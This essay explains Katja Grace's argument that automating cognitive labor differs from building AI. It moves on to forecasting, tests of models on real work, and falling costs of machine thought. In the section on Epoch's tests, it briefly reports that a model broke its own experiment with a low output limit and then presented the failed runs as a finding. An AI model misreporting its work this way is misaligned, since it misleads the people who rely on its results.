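# Katja Grace's "Automated intelligence is not AI" and the difference between automation and agents

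## What the post argues

In the short blog post *Automated intelligence is not AI* (2020), the researcher Katja Grace argues that technology can take over human mental work without being artificial intelligence. For example, a toaster replaces a person who watches bread over a fire, but it does not think. Grace wrote the post for her blog, world spirit sock puppet, and cross-posted it to the AI Impacts website on 1 November 2020 and to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

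Grace co-founded AI Impacts and is its lead researcher. The project studies the likely effects of human-level AI: when it might arrive, how much warning people would get, what it would do to the economy, and whether such systems would tend to pursue particular goals. It has produced much larger work than this post, such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, for which 2,778 AI researchers gave predictions in October 2023 about the pace and consequences of progress in their field. The 2020 post is about six hundred words long and contains no figures. Grace's background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology. The first two are evident in the post, where Grace raises a question about a definition and answers it largely by discussing costs.

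### Two ways to define AI

Cognitive labor is work that people do by thinking, such as perceiving, judging, planning and deciding. Grace's examples imply that it includes the thinking mixed into physical work. On that view, measuring, planning the cuts and noticing a loose joint are all cognitive labor for a chair-maker. Some research on automation uses a narrower notion and sorts whole tasks into mental and physical ones. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) does this with a written prompt that classes a task as mental if it calls for thinking, problem-solving and decision-making, and physical if it calls for bodily movement, exertion or strength. Under this prompt, analyzing sales data is mental and building a wooden chair is physical.

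Grace's post depends on a contrast between two definitions of AI, though the labels used here are not hers. Under the outcome definition, AI is any technology that does tasks people used to do with their minds. Under the mechanism definition, AI is a machine that itself perceives, reasons or learns, whatever tasks it takes over.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, gave a version of the outcome definition in 1968, when he described AI as the science of getting machines to do what "would require intelligence if done by men" (quoted in *Additional Perspectives regarding "Intelligence"*, 2007, a page of definitions on a Grinnell College website). Taken literally, this includes toasters, because a person needs some intelligence to brown bread evenly over a fire, though Minsky presumably did not intend to include them. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) takes a related approach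 and defines AI through the relation between an artefact and human cognitive labor. Someone who cuts wood with a saw still puts in labor of their own, whereas a chatbot displaces the labor of the person who would have written the text.

European law also defines AI by its mechanism. Under Recital 12 of the EU's AI Act, a key characteristic of an AI system is its capability to infer, which covers producing predictions or decisions from inputs and deriving models from data. Software that only executes rules written by people doesn't qualify. A translation program that learned from millions of sentences is AI on either definition. The two definitions give different results for things like toasters, and Grace examines those cases.

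### The argument and its four examples

Grace's target is the habit of thinking of AI as "whatever technology ultimately automates human cognitive labor". She says only that she questions the equivalence, and she does so by looking at automation that has already happened. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. If the outcome definition is right, any technology that takes over human cognitive labor is AI.
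2. Several ordinary devices have taken over human cognitive labor.
3. Those devices are not AI in the usual sense, because nothing they do resembles thinking.
4. So the outcome definition is wrong, and automating cognitive labor is a different thing from building AI.

Grace's first example is the toaster. Someone toasting bread by a fire has to keep looking at it, recognize how done it is, and move it. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable source of heat for the right length of time, so it doesn't need to recognize how done the bread is or make corrections. The toaster's history fits her account well. People had to stand over early electric toasters to stop the bread from burning, and Charles Strite's pop-up toaster, patented in 1921, removed that need. Her account best suits toasters with a timer. Some later models instead cut the heat when a small metal strip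 bends in the warmth coming off the toast, which is a crude measurement of the state of the bread.

Cleaning an oven by hand takes a surprising amount of thought. The cleaner has to tell one kind of residue from another, plan how to remove it, and carry out the plan. A self-cleaning oven heats itself to about 500 °C and burns the residue to ash, so it doesn't need to tell grease from burnt cheese.

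To carve a chocolate rabbit, a person needs to know in some detail what a rabbit looks like and how to move a knife to reproduce those details in the chocolate. With a mold, all of the knowledge about rabbits is in the shape of the tin. Grace allows that melting and pouring the chocolate may still involve intelligence, but she thinks nobody would call a rabbit-shaped tin artificial intelligence. That claim is the post's clearest statement of the third step above.

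The last example is pouring orange juice. A person identifies the glass and the juice, judges their relative positions, and watches both while moving them. Grace describes a dispenser with a button that a glass can press only from a narrow range of positions, all of which put the glass under the tap. Pressing the button opens the tap, so the machine never has to find the glass.

Grace acknowledges that thought went into these devices. She writes that one could say the toaster's shape embodies a lot of intelligence, or that intelligence went into creating a tool that has none. Either way, a designer did the thinking earlier, and the machine does not repeat it when the bread goes in. The replies on LessWrong mainly dispute whether a device like that automates the thinking or only makes it unnecessary.

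Each of the four kitchen devices took over some perception and judgment as well as manual work, so machines were substituting for thought before computers existed. These early cases are easy to miss because the substitutes look nothing like thought. They complicate the familiar account in *AI and the Economy* (2026) that earlier machines mainly substituted for physical effort and complemented human thinking, while AI increasingly substitutes for the thinking itself. That account may well be true of what machines mostly did, and four examples could hardly overturn it.

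One clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition, and the rabbit mold is probably the best of the four, since nothing in it moves or measures anything. Someone attached to the outcome definition could accept the result and call the mold a very simple AI, but then the word would no longer refer to what most people worry or get excited about. A better defense rests on the word "ultimately". Perhaps people who talk this way mean the technology that will one day do nearly all human mental work, in which case a mold that does one small part of it would not count. The examples would then be evidence about how automation tends to go, which is weaker than refuting a definition. Grace's explanations of the pattern matter more on that reading, because a pattern with a cause is more likely to continue.

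### Why the replacements do not think

Part of Grace's explanation is that people often use thought on a task where another resource would also work, because a little more thought is easy for them and the other resource is scarce. In her example, someone could make toast with hardly any attention by leaving a lot of bread at different distances from the fire and eating the slice that comes out well. This uses more bread but takes little thought beyond planning it and choosing a slice at the end. Humans had plenty of intelligence and not much bread, so they watched the slice they had.

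The many-slices method is a bit silly, but much of the argument depends on it. If it would work at all, then making toast never required anyone to watch it. People watched it because bread was expensive and watching was the cheaper way to get toast. Whether a task counts as cognitive labor therefore depends partly on prices, and there is no reason to expect that a machine for the same task will have to do the thinking that people did because it was cheaper. An inventor's choice of how to automate the task also depends on prices, but on those of the inventor's own day. If computers cannot yet do what brains do, the inventor cannot buy artificial thought at any price, but metal is cheap, so the toaster is made of metal.

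Her other explanation concerns the effort or expense of setting up what Grace calls an inflexible system, which solves one recurring problem without thinking about it. Flexible intelligence is thinking that people can apply to many different problems as they come up. People keep it on hand anyway because it is useful for so much, but nobody already has the perfect system for a problem they have only just met, so they start by thinking. If the problem keeps coming back, it can become worth setting up the right system once, which frees their intelligence for something else.

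Grace puts no numbers on this. A simple break-even calculation, which is an illustration and not part of her post, makes the reasoning easier to check. Let F be the set-up cost of the tool, h the cost of the thinking each time the task comes up, and t the cost of running the tool each time. After n uses, thinking has cost nh in total and the tool has cost F + nt. As long as h is larger than t, the tool is the cheaper choice once

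n > F / (h − t).

Suppose a toaster costs $30 (F), the attention needed to toast one slice without it is worth $1 (h), and running it costs 5 cents a slice (t). Then F / (h − t) is 30 / 0.95, or about 31.6, so the toaster has paid for itself by the 32nd slice. Someone who eats a slice every morning gets there in about a month. Someone who wants toast twice a year needs sixteen years, and might do just as well toasting bread over a fire. These prices are invented, and h is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the value of whatever else the person could have been thinking about.

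The relative-cost explanation depends on F, h and t, the prices of thought and of its substitutes, while the set-up explanation also depends on n, the number of times the problem recurs. It makes no sense to design a toaster for a single slice, however cheap metal gets, and people will keep doing a daily task themselves if the tool for it is very expensive.

### How far the post goes

Grace's four household examples show that machines can replace thought without thinking. They don't show how often this happens, and the post has no data on it, although Grace writes as though automation usually works this way. She also picked tasks whose materials, such as slices of bread and glasses, vary very little. *AI and the Economy* lists translation, customer service and software development among the work AI can now do in part or in full. In these activities each case differs from the last, and the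 post offers no equivalent of the rabbit mold for any of them.

Grace also makes no forecast. She explicitly limits her explanation from relative cost to tasks that people automate "before we have computers that can act very similarly to brains". The break-even formula shows why she needed this limit. If machine thinking brought h down from $1 to 10 cents, the $30 toaster would take 600 slices to pay for itself, and if h fell below t, it never would. But designing tools also takes thought, so cheaper thinking would lower F too, which would help tools pay for themselves sooner. The post doesn't discuss which effect would be larger. It puts no such limit on the explanation from set-up cost, which could hold in a world full of thinking machines as long as their thinking still cost something.

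The post does not mention agents, goals or risk. An agent is a system that pursues goals of its own by choosing actions in the world. Current definitions agree on most of this. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy to achieve specific goals. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds making plans, adapting over several uncertain steps, and working with little or no human oversight. The goals often come from users, who commonly state them in ordinary language, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. They are the agent's own in the limited sense that it works out for itself which steps will reach them. A toaster has a purpose, but that purpose belongs to the people who make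 and use it, and the toaster does not choose its actions.

Grace's 2020 post distinguishes devices that replace thinking from machines that think. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between automation and agents, which the post does not cover. A machine might think, in the sense of classifying images or predicting the next word of a text, without pursuing any goal in the world. Grace discusses the difference between automation and agents elsewhere, most recently in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), whose title pairs the two.

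## Replacing a task and automating the thinking in it

One commenter on Grace's LessWrong post objected that a toaster removes the need for cognitive labor, or replaces it with a task that involves no thinking, rather than automating it. A machine that automated the labor would need information about the state of the bread and the heat of the fire to decide where to hold the bread, when to turn it and when to stop.

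### Two meanings of "automate"

Grace's wording leaves room for this objection. Her opening sentence is about technology that "automates" cognitive labor, but when she introduces her examples, she writes about labor being "replaced". The examples count against the outcome definition only if replacing labor is one way of automating it.

On the commenter's strict usage, a machine automates cognitive labor only if it does the perceiving, judging or deciding itself. None of Grace's four devices does this, so none is a counterexample. The outcome definition then means that AI is any technology that itself does the perceiving, judging and deciding people used to do, which is nearly true and very close to the mechanism definition. On Grace's looser usage, a device automates a mental task whenever people get the result without doing the thinking. The rabbit mold then automates the carver's mental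 work, but hardly anybody would call it AI, so the outcome definition fails.

Ordinary software is the main reason for the "nearly". The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, notes that a computer processing a payroll or alphabetizing a list of names follows almost the same procedure as the people who used to do it. That looks like automation even in the strict sense, yet such rule-following programs are not AI under the EU's AI Act. Toasters that use a bending metal strip are also hard to classify, because the strip's measurement determines when to stop, which is one of the commenter's three questions. Few people would call this judging, but it is hard to say how much more a toaster would have to do before they did.

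Much of the dispute may be about the word "automate". In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses disagreements that arise only because people use a term differently, and suggests banning the term to see whether they still disagree about anything. Without "automate", Grace and the commenter could agree that nobody has to watch the bread any more, that the toaster doesn't watch it either, and that toast comes out. They would then have nothing left to argue about regarding the toaster. The commenter seems to have suspected this, and ended by wondering whether other people used these phrases differently.

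But Chalmers also thinks that words sometimes matter, because something practical depends on what they cover. A clerk who hears that AI will automate office work wants to know whether the job will disappear. Grace's looser usage is right for that purpose, because a redesigned form that makes the clerk's checking unnecessary takes away as much work as a program that does the checking. A regulator deciding which products fall under a law on AI needs a stricter usage.

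Mixing the two usages of "automate" in a single argument can make it invalid. Someone might reason that AI is whatever automates thinking, that machines will soon automate a certain job, and that machines that think will therefore be doing that job. The first premise is plausible only on the strict usage, while the evidence for the second may show only that the job will disappear. Grace's examples are a good reason to reject this inference, however people choose to use the word.

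### Changing the surroundings

Another commenter also found the post's opening claim odd, and partly blamed having read too much of David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher. The commenter immediately thought that most cognitive labor "isn't automated by technology but obviated", usually by engineering the environment. The juice dispenser fits this description best, since its design removes the need to find out where the glass is. The commenter gave no more evidence for "most" than Grace gives for her own generalization. However, engineering the environment was a well-known method by 2020, and Autor had described it in some detail.

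Autor examines how engineers computerize tasks whose rules nobody can state. Conventional programming requires telling a computer exactly what to do, but the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Engineers can get around this with environmental control or machine learning. Environmental control means simplifying the surroundings or the task until an inflexible machine can do the job. In machine learning, a program infers from many examples how to do something that nobody has managed to spell out.

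Robots install windshields in new cars on assembly lines, but technicians replace broken ones. When Autor was writing, no robot was adaptable enough to remove the old glass, prepare the frame and fit the new glass. A factory robot doesn't need that adaptability because the factory supplies the same car in the same position every time.

Roads are a much larger example. Cars need smooth, hard ground, which is rare in nature, so people leveled and paved land for them. Autor cites an estimate that roads, parking lots and similar surfaces cover 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 US states, about the area of Ohio. Setting up for a fixed tool can therefore cost far more than the tool itself, although some tools, such as toasters, need little more than a socket and sliced bread.

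His most detailed case is Kiva Systems, a warehouse robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. In the warehouses of other large online retailers, workers ran and climbed among the shelves to find what customers had ordered. Kiva's robots drive under a rack of shelves, lift it slightly and carry it to a worker. Software chooses the rack, and a laser pointer shows the worker which item to take. The worker still picks up and packs every item, because the robots could not recognize and handle thousands of different products. Replacement looks nearly complete in Grace's kitchen examples, but at Kiva engineers made one part of the job regular enough for simple robots and left the irregular part to people. The software also takes over planning that somebody would otherwise have to do, so the case isn't purely one of environmental control.

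Machine learning works differently, which Autor illustrates with the problem of recognizing a chair. A programmer might list legs, arms, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no arms or no back, and a looser list would include tables. A learning program uses a large number of labeled pictures to find which features are statistically associated with the label "chair". The program does the recognizing itself, without anyone having to simplify the chairs, so it automates this bit of perception in the strict sense. Autor thought the results in 2014 were inconsistent, and he relayed a doubt about whether such programs could grasp that a chair is for sitting on. His assessment of the tools is long out of date, but the distinction between the two methods is still useful.

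Environmental control suits engineers who can decide what the surroundings will look like, as in a factory. Learning is more attractive where the cases vary and nobody can prevent that. Six years before Grace, Autor came to a general conclusion close to hers, that getting machines to do human tasks "does not necessarily entail equipping machines with human capabilities".

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the same practice "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space where a robot can work. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) argued that people had been building such envelopes around their machines for decades without fully noticing, first inside appliances and factories and then almost everywhere. His standard example is the dishwasher. Engineers build a waterproof box that suits what a simple machine can do, and people put the dishes in it, so nobody has to build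 a humanoid robot to stand at the sink.

In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, Floridi (2019) explains why this works. He rates tasks from 0 to 1 on complexity, which is the computation they take in steps and memory, and on difficulty, which is the skill they take. Tying shoelaces is simple but difficult, washing dishes can take many steps but little skill, and ironing shirts is both complex and difficult. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so it helps to redesign a task to need less skill, even if it then needs many more steps. Nike's self-lacing shoe of 2016 adjusts its fit with a sensor, a motor and cables, which avoids having to build a robot that can tie a bow. Floridi admits that the difficulty scale is rough, because there is no standard unit of skill.

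Floridi also says that the more sophisticated a machine's abilities are, the less enveloping it needs. Better machines should then be able to do some tasks without a box built around them, though he expected most household robots to keep looking like washing machines. Both he and Autor extend the idea to driverless cars. Floridi also raises a drawback that Grace's post leaves out. People may have to adapt to surroundings that suit the machines, because that is sometimes the only way to make the machines work. People do this in a small way when they load a dishwasher, rinsing each plate and looking for a slot that fits it.

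### Where the thinking went

The rabbit mold fits the idea of obviated labor less well than the toaster does, because a chocolate rabbit still has to look like a rabbit, and somebody has to know what rabbits look like. One commenter argued that the mold's designer had to do enough thinking to make it, and that using it afterward saves people from repeating that work and reduces the number who need the knowledge. On this view, the thinking has moved to an earlier time, and the factory reuses it with every rabbit.

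A short reply, apparently by Grace, agreed that the last paragraph of the post was about this kind of thing. The designer's thinking is part of the work of setting up the tool. To use invented figures, if the design takes ten hours of thought and the factory casts 10,000 rabbits, each rabbit takes 3.6 seconds of the designer's thinking. A carver would need to think for much longer per rabbit and would also need to know about rabbits, which the person pouring the chocolate does not.

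The outcome definition still fails despite this objection, because the mold does no thinking. But the objection does show that the mold can't replace the thinking that went into the original design. It only saves people from repeating that thinking when the same design will do again. If a customer wants a rabbit playing the trumpet, somebody has to think through a new design.

Other commenters added more examples of stored thought, and one suggested the multiplication table. Somebody worked out the products once, and everyone since has been able to look them up. A table that goes up to 12 × 12 is useless for 13 × 17, but a pocket calculator can find the answer because it carries out the multiplication each time. Both save a person from multiplying, but on the strict usage the calculator is much better described as automating the arithmetic, because the table only stores answers.

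Textbooks are a less clear case. The commenter who proposed them noted that a textbook can teach and explain things although it isn't intelligent. It saves teachers from giving the same explanation every year. But a large part of a teacher's mental work is noticing when a student has misunderstood something, which a textbook can't do. A textbook therefore replaces some of the teacher's cognitive labor and may shift some of it onto the reader, who has to think harder without a teacher's help.

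The commenter who defended the mold's designer also imagined a machine that supplies a rabbit mold on request, and thought it would be harder to argue that this machine isn't AI. It could be narrow AI if it only searched advertisements for the words "mold", "chocolate" and "rabbit" and suggested the best match. A program that designed new molds from earlier examples would be more general. The most general version would start from a library covering chocolate makers, Easter, materials science, human vision and cartoon rabbits.

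All three might deliver the same tin, so the outcome definition can't distinguish them on that order. They differ in what else each machine could do if the next request were more unusual. The example also shows that fixed tools and AI can work in sequence. The design program would automate the designer's thinking, but the mold it designed would still be a piece of metal with no thinking in it.

### Acting without understanding

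One commenter connected the post to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that things can have reasons for what they do without understanding those reasons. The reasons come from design, by people or by evolution. The rabbit mold's ears have their shape for a reason, but only the designer understood it. Dennett's talk *If Brains Are Computers, What Kind of Computers Are They?* (2013) sums up the idea as "competence without comprehension". Dennett notes that before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title, and the job required understanding arithmetic. Alan Turing realized that a machine could do arithmetic without understanding it.

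The strict usage of "automate" is hard to apply to a calculator. A calculator goes through the steps of arithmetic, so it automates the thinking if thinking consists of those steps, but not if understanding is an essential part of thinking. Neither the LessWrong objection nor Grace's phrase about things that don't seem cognitive settles which view is right. Banning a word doesn't end this disagreement, because people who agree on everything a calculator does can still disagree about what human thinking is.

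The discussion then turned to Dennett's "stances", which are ways of predicting what something will do. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains them with a chess computer. From the physical stance, a person predicts the computer's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature, as a repairer does when it has come unplugged. From the design stance, a person relies on what the parts are for and assumes they will work. From the intentional stance, a person treats the computer as having information and goals, and predicts its move by working out which one would be most rational. An opponent has to use the intentional stance, since even the designers of the best chess computers could no longer predict the machines' moves from the program.

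A commenter suggested using the intentional stance to understand the post's examples. Another replied that the design stance was the relevant one, because knowing what a rabbit mold is for helps us understand it, while attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't. The first commenter looked up the terms and agreed.

The same test works on a toaster with a timer. If someone puts in a slice that is already brown, a person who treated the toaster as wanting good toast and knowing the state of the slice would expect it to stop early. Anyone who knows about the timer would correctly predict that it will run for the full time and burn the bread. The stances distinguish between devices we can predict from their design alone and machines that are easier to predict as if they were reasoning. They can't prove that a machine thinks. Dennett says that choosing a stance is a practical decision, and that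 his definition does not require the chess computer really to have beliefs.

The commenter who introduced Dennett thought that building in reasons beforehand has limits, and that a system that has to adapt to a wide range of tasks does much better with some understanding of its own. The commenter therefore expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, to have some flexible intelligence, because this would give it an advantage in complex tasks such as language. This fits Grace's explanation, which is based on the effort of setting up a tool, since few sentences recur often enough to justify a tool of their own. The systems that came to handle language best were general models that people can use for many kinds of problem. Even Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, says they are extraordinarily successful at processing text, though he denies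 that they understand it.

That denial is part of Floridi's general view of AI. Like Grace, he thinks that doing a task well is no evidence of thinking, and in 2011 he wrote that artificial companions could succeed at their tasks with "the intelligence of a toaster". But in a 2019 article he adopts the definition of AI from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, under which a machine should behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Grace questions this outcome-based definition and keeps the ordinary association between AI and thinking, which Floridi gives up.

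Taken literally, the Dartmouth wording counts the toaster as AI, as Minsky's did. Floridi narrows it by describing AI as a resource of interactive, autonomous and often self-learning agency. Those conditions would exclude the rabbit mold, but they describe how a system works as well as what it achieves, so they bring back part of the mechanism definition.

Floridi's evidence that language models lack understanding is also weaker than it was. He reported that ChatGPT failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, who is Laura. He added that such errors tend not to last long, and later models answer questions like this easily. One can still argue that they do so without understanding, but that argument has to rest on how the models work.

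Floridi uses "agency" to mean the ability to act successfully and, in newer systems, to learn to act better. A wave changes a beach, he says, but can't learn to change it differently. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes systems that act effectively without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. A system can have this kind of agency without having goals of its own. The chess app on Floridi's phone has it because it plays well, whether or not it pursues anything.

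Wong (2025) objects that much of the literature, including Floridi's 2023 editorial, assumes that artificial systems are agents that can act, and never asks how that is possible. The objection is partly fair, because "acting successfully" already includes the idea of acting. Floridi could reply that by "acting" he means only producing useful effects and adjusting to results. That would answer the objection, but a system could then be an agent in his sense even if the only goals involved were those of its users.

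## What the distinction changes in forecasts

Grace's post makes no forecast, so any conclusions drawn from it about the future of AI are the reader's own. It is mainly useful to forecasters as a warning against three common inferences.

A machine can take over a task without any progress in AI. Elevator operators used to judge by eye when the car was level with the floor. Automatic leveling and push buttons made that judgment unnecessary, and the occupation almost disappeared without any advance in machine perception. Anyone tracking AI progress by counting lost occupations would have wrongly counted this one as an advance.

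A machine can do a task without the skills a person uses for it. Forecasts can therefore be wrong if they list the abilities a job takes, such as recognizing objects or making plans, and estimate when machines will have each one. For oven cleaning, this method would have meant waiting for a robot that could tell grease from burnt cheese, and the estimate would have been decades too late.

People may also lose a task to machines that lack humanlike intelligence. Kiva's robots could not recognize the products they carried, but workers in the warehouses that used them still stopped walking the aisles to find things. So even if AI can't do someone's job, that job may not be secure.

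Forecasters who treat automation as progress in AI will overestimate how advanced AI is. They will also expect automation to take longer than it will if they assume that machines need human skills. This doesn't prove any particular forecast wrong, because some tasks will have to wait for better AI. The post doesn't explain how to tell in advance which tasks engineers can redesign so that they no longer require thinking.

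### What the survey questions count

Forecasting questions often don't specify which kind of machine would count. In the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues asked about two broad milestones. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" comes when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can carry out each occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

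As of 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

Both milestones are defined by outcomes and do not specify how the machines work. A toaster already meets the standard for toasting bread, except that someone has to load it. In principle, a large collection of fixed tools could meet the standard for many other tasks.

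But fixed tools could hardly meet the definition for every task. It requires machines to be cheaper than people, and by the break-even formula a tool for a rare task may never repay its set-up cost. Designing the tools is also one of the tasks that machines would have to do. So high-level machine intelligence almost certainly requires machines with flexible intelligence, although the definition doesn't mention it. The distinction matters more for forecasts of partial automation. For example, a prediction that machines will do half of today's office tasks by 2035 could come true through either better models or simpler paperwork.

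The definitions don't easily explain the 69-year gap between the two dates. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The wording about occupations even seems to allow fixed tools more readily, since engineers could build a different machine for each occupation. Yet respondents put full automation of labor much later. They may have pictured real jobs when asked about occupations and an abstract capability when asked about tasks, which would make both dates weak evidence about when any particular kind of machine will arrive.

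In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She proposes asking how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped working. In every major sector, she says, the answer is and always has been 100%. Farms have far more machinery than in the year 1000, but the combine harvesters would sit idle without people.

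This is also an outcome measure, but the spread of fixed tools has hardly affected it. A plow replaces a lot of labor, but someone still has to decide where to take it and what to do when it breaks. Cotra's question is therefore better for forecasting when machines will supply the flexible intelligence themselves, though a count of automated tasks is better for forecasting how many farm workers will be needed.

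### Tests on real work

The research organization Epoch AI has tried to measure how much of its own work AI could do. In the October test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

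*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. At 65%, a person would still have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then treated those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none of the six met the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

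The Remote Labor Index counts more strictly. It gives AI agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and counts a project only if human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. Epoch's October leaders would have scored zero if Epoch had counted only finished tasks.

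Neither measure would register that somebody had redesigned the work so that a task was no longer needed. Suppose Epoch adopted a chart template that fixed the colors, the layout and the amount of text. A designer would have less to decide, and ordinary charting software might do the rest. If the test kept the old design task, the models would score the same as before. If Epoch dropped the task because nobody did it any more, the score might change, but only because the list of tasks had changed. A log of how designers spend their hours would show the change in their work.

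Epoch's test can even leave out work that AI does take over. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Keeping a twelfth task with a perfect score would have raised an average of 65% to about 68%, if all tasks counted equally. The test is still good evidence about what general models can do, but it is much weaker evidence about how much human thinking an organization still needs.

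### When thought becomes the cheap input

Grace limited her explanation from relative cost to the time before computers could act very much like brains. Whether it still applies to a task depends on whether anyone can buy machine thought that is good enough for that task, which is a simpler question than how brainlike current models are. Epoch can now buy such thought for basic charts but not for designing experiments, so the explanation is ceasing to apply one task at a time.

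Machine thought is quickly getting cheaper for tasks it can do well enough. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, a figure that the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

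The relative-cost explanation then implies the reverse, that machine thinking could replace environmental control. The toaster's inventor had to make do with metal, but an office manager today may find that a model is the cheapest option and use it where an earlier manager would have redesigned the paperwork. Many forms have a separate box for each character so that a simple machine can read them. If a model can read an ordinary letter for a fraction of a cent, customers can go back to writing letters.

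A milder version of this has happened before. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. Firms used this cheap computation for tasks with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping. Models can now do many tasks whose steps nobody has written down, so cheap machine thought can spread much further.

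Benchmark prices make useful thought look cheaper than it is, because they track the cost of a fixed level of performance, while many jobs need the newest models, which can be expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. A person, an older model or a fixed tool may still be cheaper for those tasks.

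### Tools that AI writes

Grace's other explanation, based on set-up cost, can still hold if machine thinking becomes cheap, because designing a tool also takes thinking. Suppose a model can sort an invoice for $0.10, or spend $5 writing a script that sorts invoices for free. The script breaks even at 50 invoices. If thinking becomes ten times cheaper, writing the script costs $0.50 and sorting an invoice directly costs $0.01, so the script still breaks even at 50 invoices.

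The price cancels out because it affects both sides equally. Let p be the price of a unit of thought, D the number of units needed to design the script, and d the number needed to sort one invoice. If the script costs nothing to run, it pays once

n > Dp / dp = D / d.

Whether the tool is worth designing depends on how much more thinking it takes to design it than to do the task once. When thinking gets cheaper, the tool becomes less necessary and easier to design in the same proportion. This answers a question the post leaves open, at least in this simple case.

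The result changes if part of the tool's cost isn't machine thought. Suppose a person has to spend $20 worth of time checking the script. At the original prices, the script pays for itself after 250 invoices, since 25 / 0.10 = 250. Once thinking is ten times cheaper, that takes 2,050 invoices, because the check still costs $20. Similarly, if the script costs half a cent per invoice to run, it stops being worthwhile when a model can sort an invoice for half a cent.

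The price drop also shrinks the savings. For 1,000 invoices and no checking, the script saves $95 at the original prices but only $9.50 at the new ones. A small firm might reasonably decide not to write a script for that amount, but a bank with 100 million documents would still write one. The bank might also want a script because the same input always gives the same result. The script would still have trouble with invoices in unfamiliar formats, and the obvious solution is to let it handle the usual formats and send the rest to the model.

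Programmers already use models to produce fixed tools on a much larger scale. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervised Claude as it converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Claude supplied flexible intelligence, handling whatever each piece of code required, but the result is an ordinary program that runs without a model. The case shows how inexpensive machine thought can lead to more fixed tools as well as fewer, though it isn't an example of AI turning a human task into software for the first time, since Bun was already a fixed tool before the rewrite.

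If models are used mostly to write scripts, forecasters could easily miss much of AI's effect on office work, because the scripts aren't AI under the mechanism definition. The invoice script only follows rules, whoever wrote them. A survey of how many invoices AI systems sort would find none at the bank, even though AI had removed the need for anyone to sort them.

### The case of driverless cars

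Driving is harder to classify than toast or invoices, because engineers have both simplified the surroundings and built machines that perceive. In 2014, Autor likened Google's experimental car to a train running on invisible tracks. The car compared its sensor data with detailed maps that engineers had prepared. It could brake for a pedestrian, but the human operator had to take over when the car met an unexpected detour or a crossing guard in place of a traffic signal. On this account, much of the car's apparent flexibility came from the engineers' work on the maps.

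Google's project became Waymo, which now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study covering about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

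Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied a lot by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) lists crash rates 76% below human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco. The cars may do best on more regular streets, but human crash rates also differ between cities, so the percentages alone can't show whether they do.

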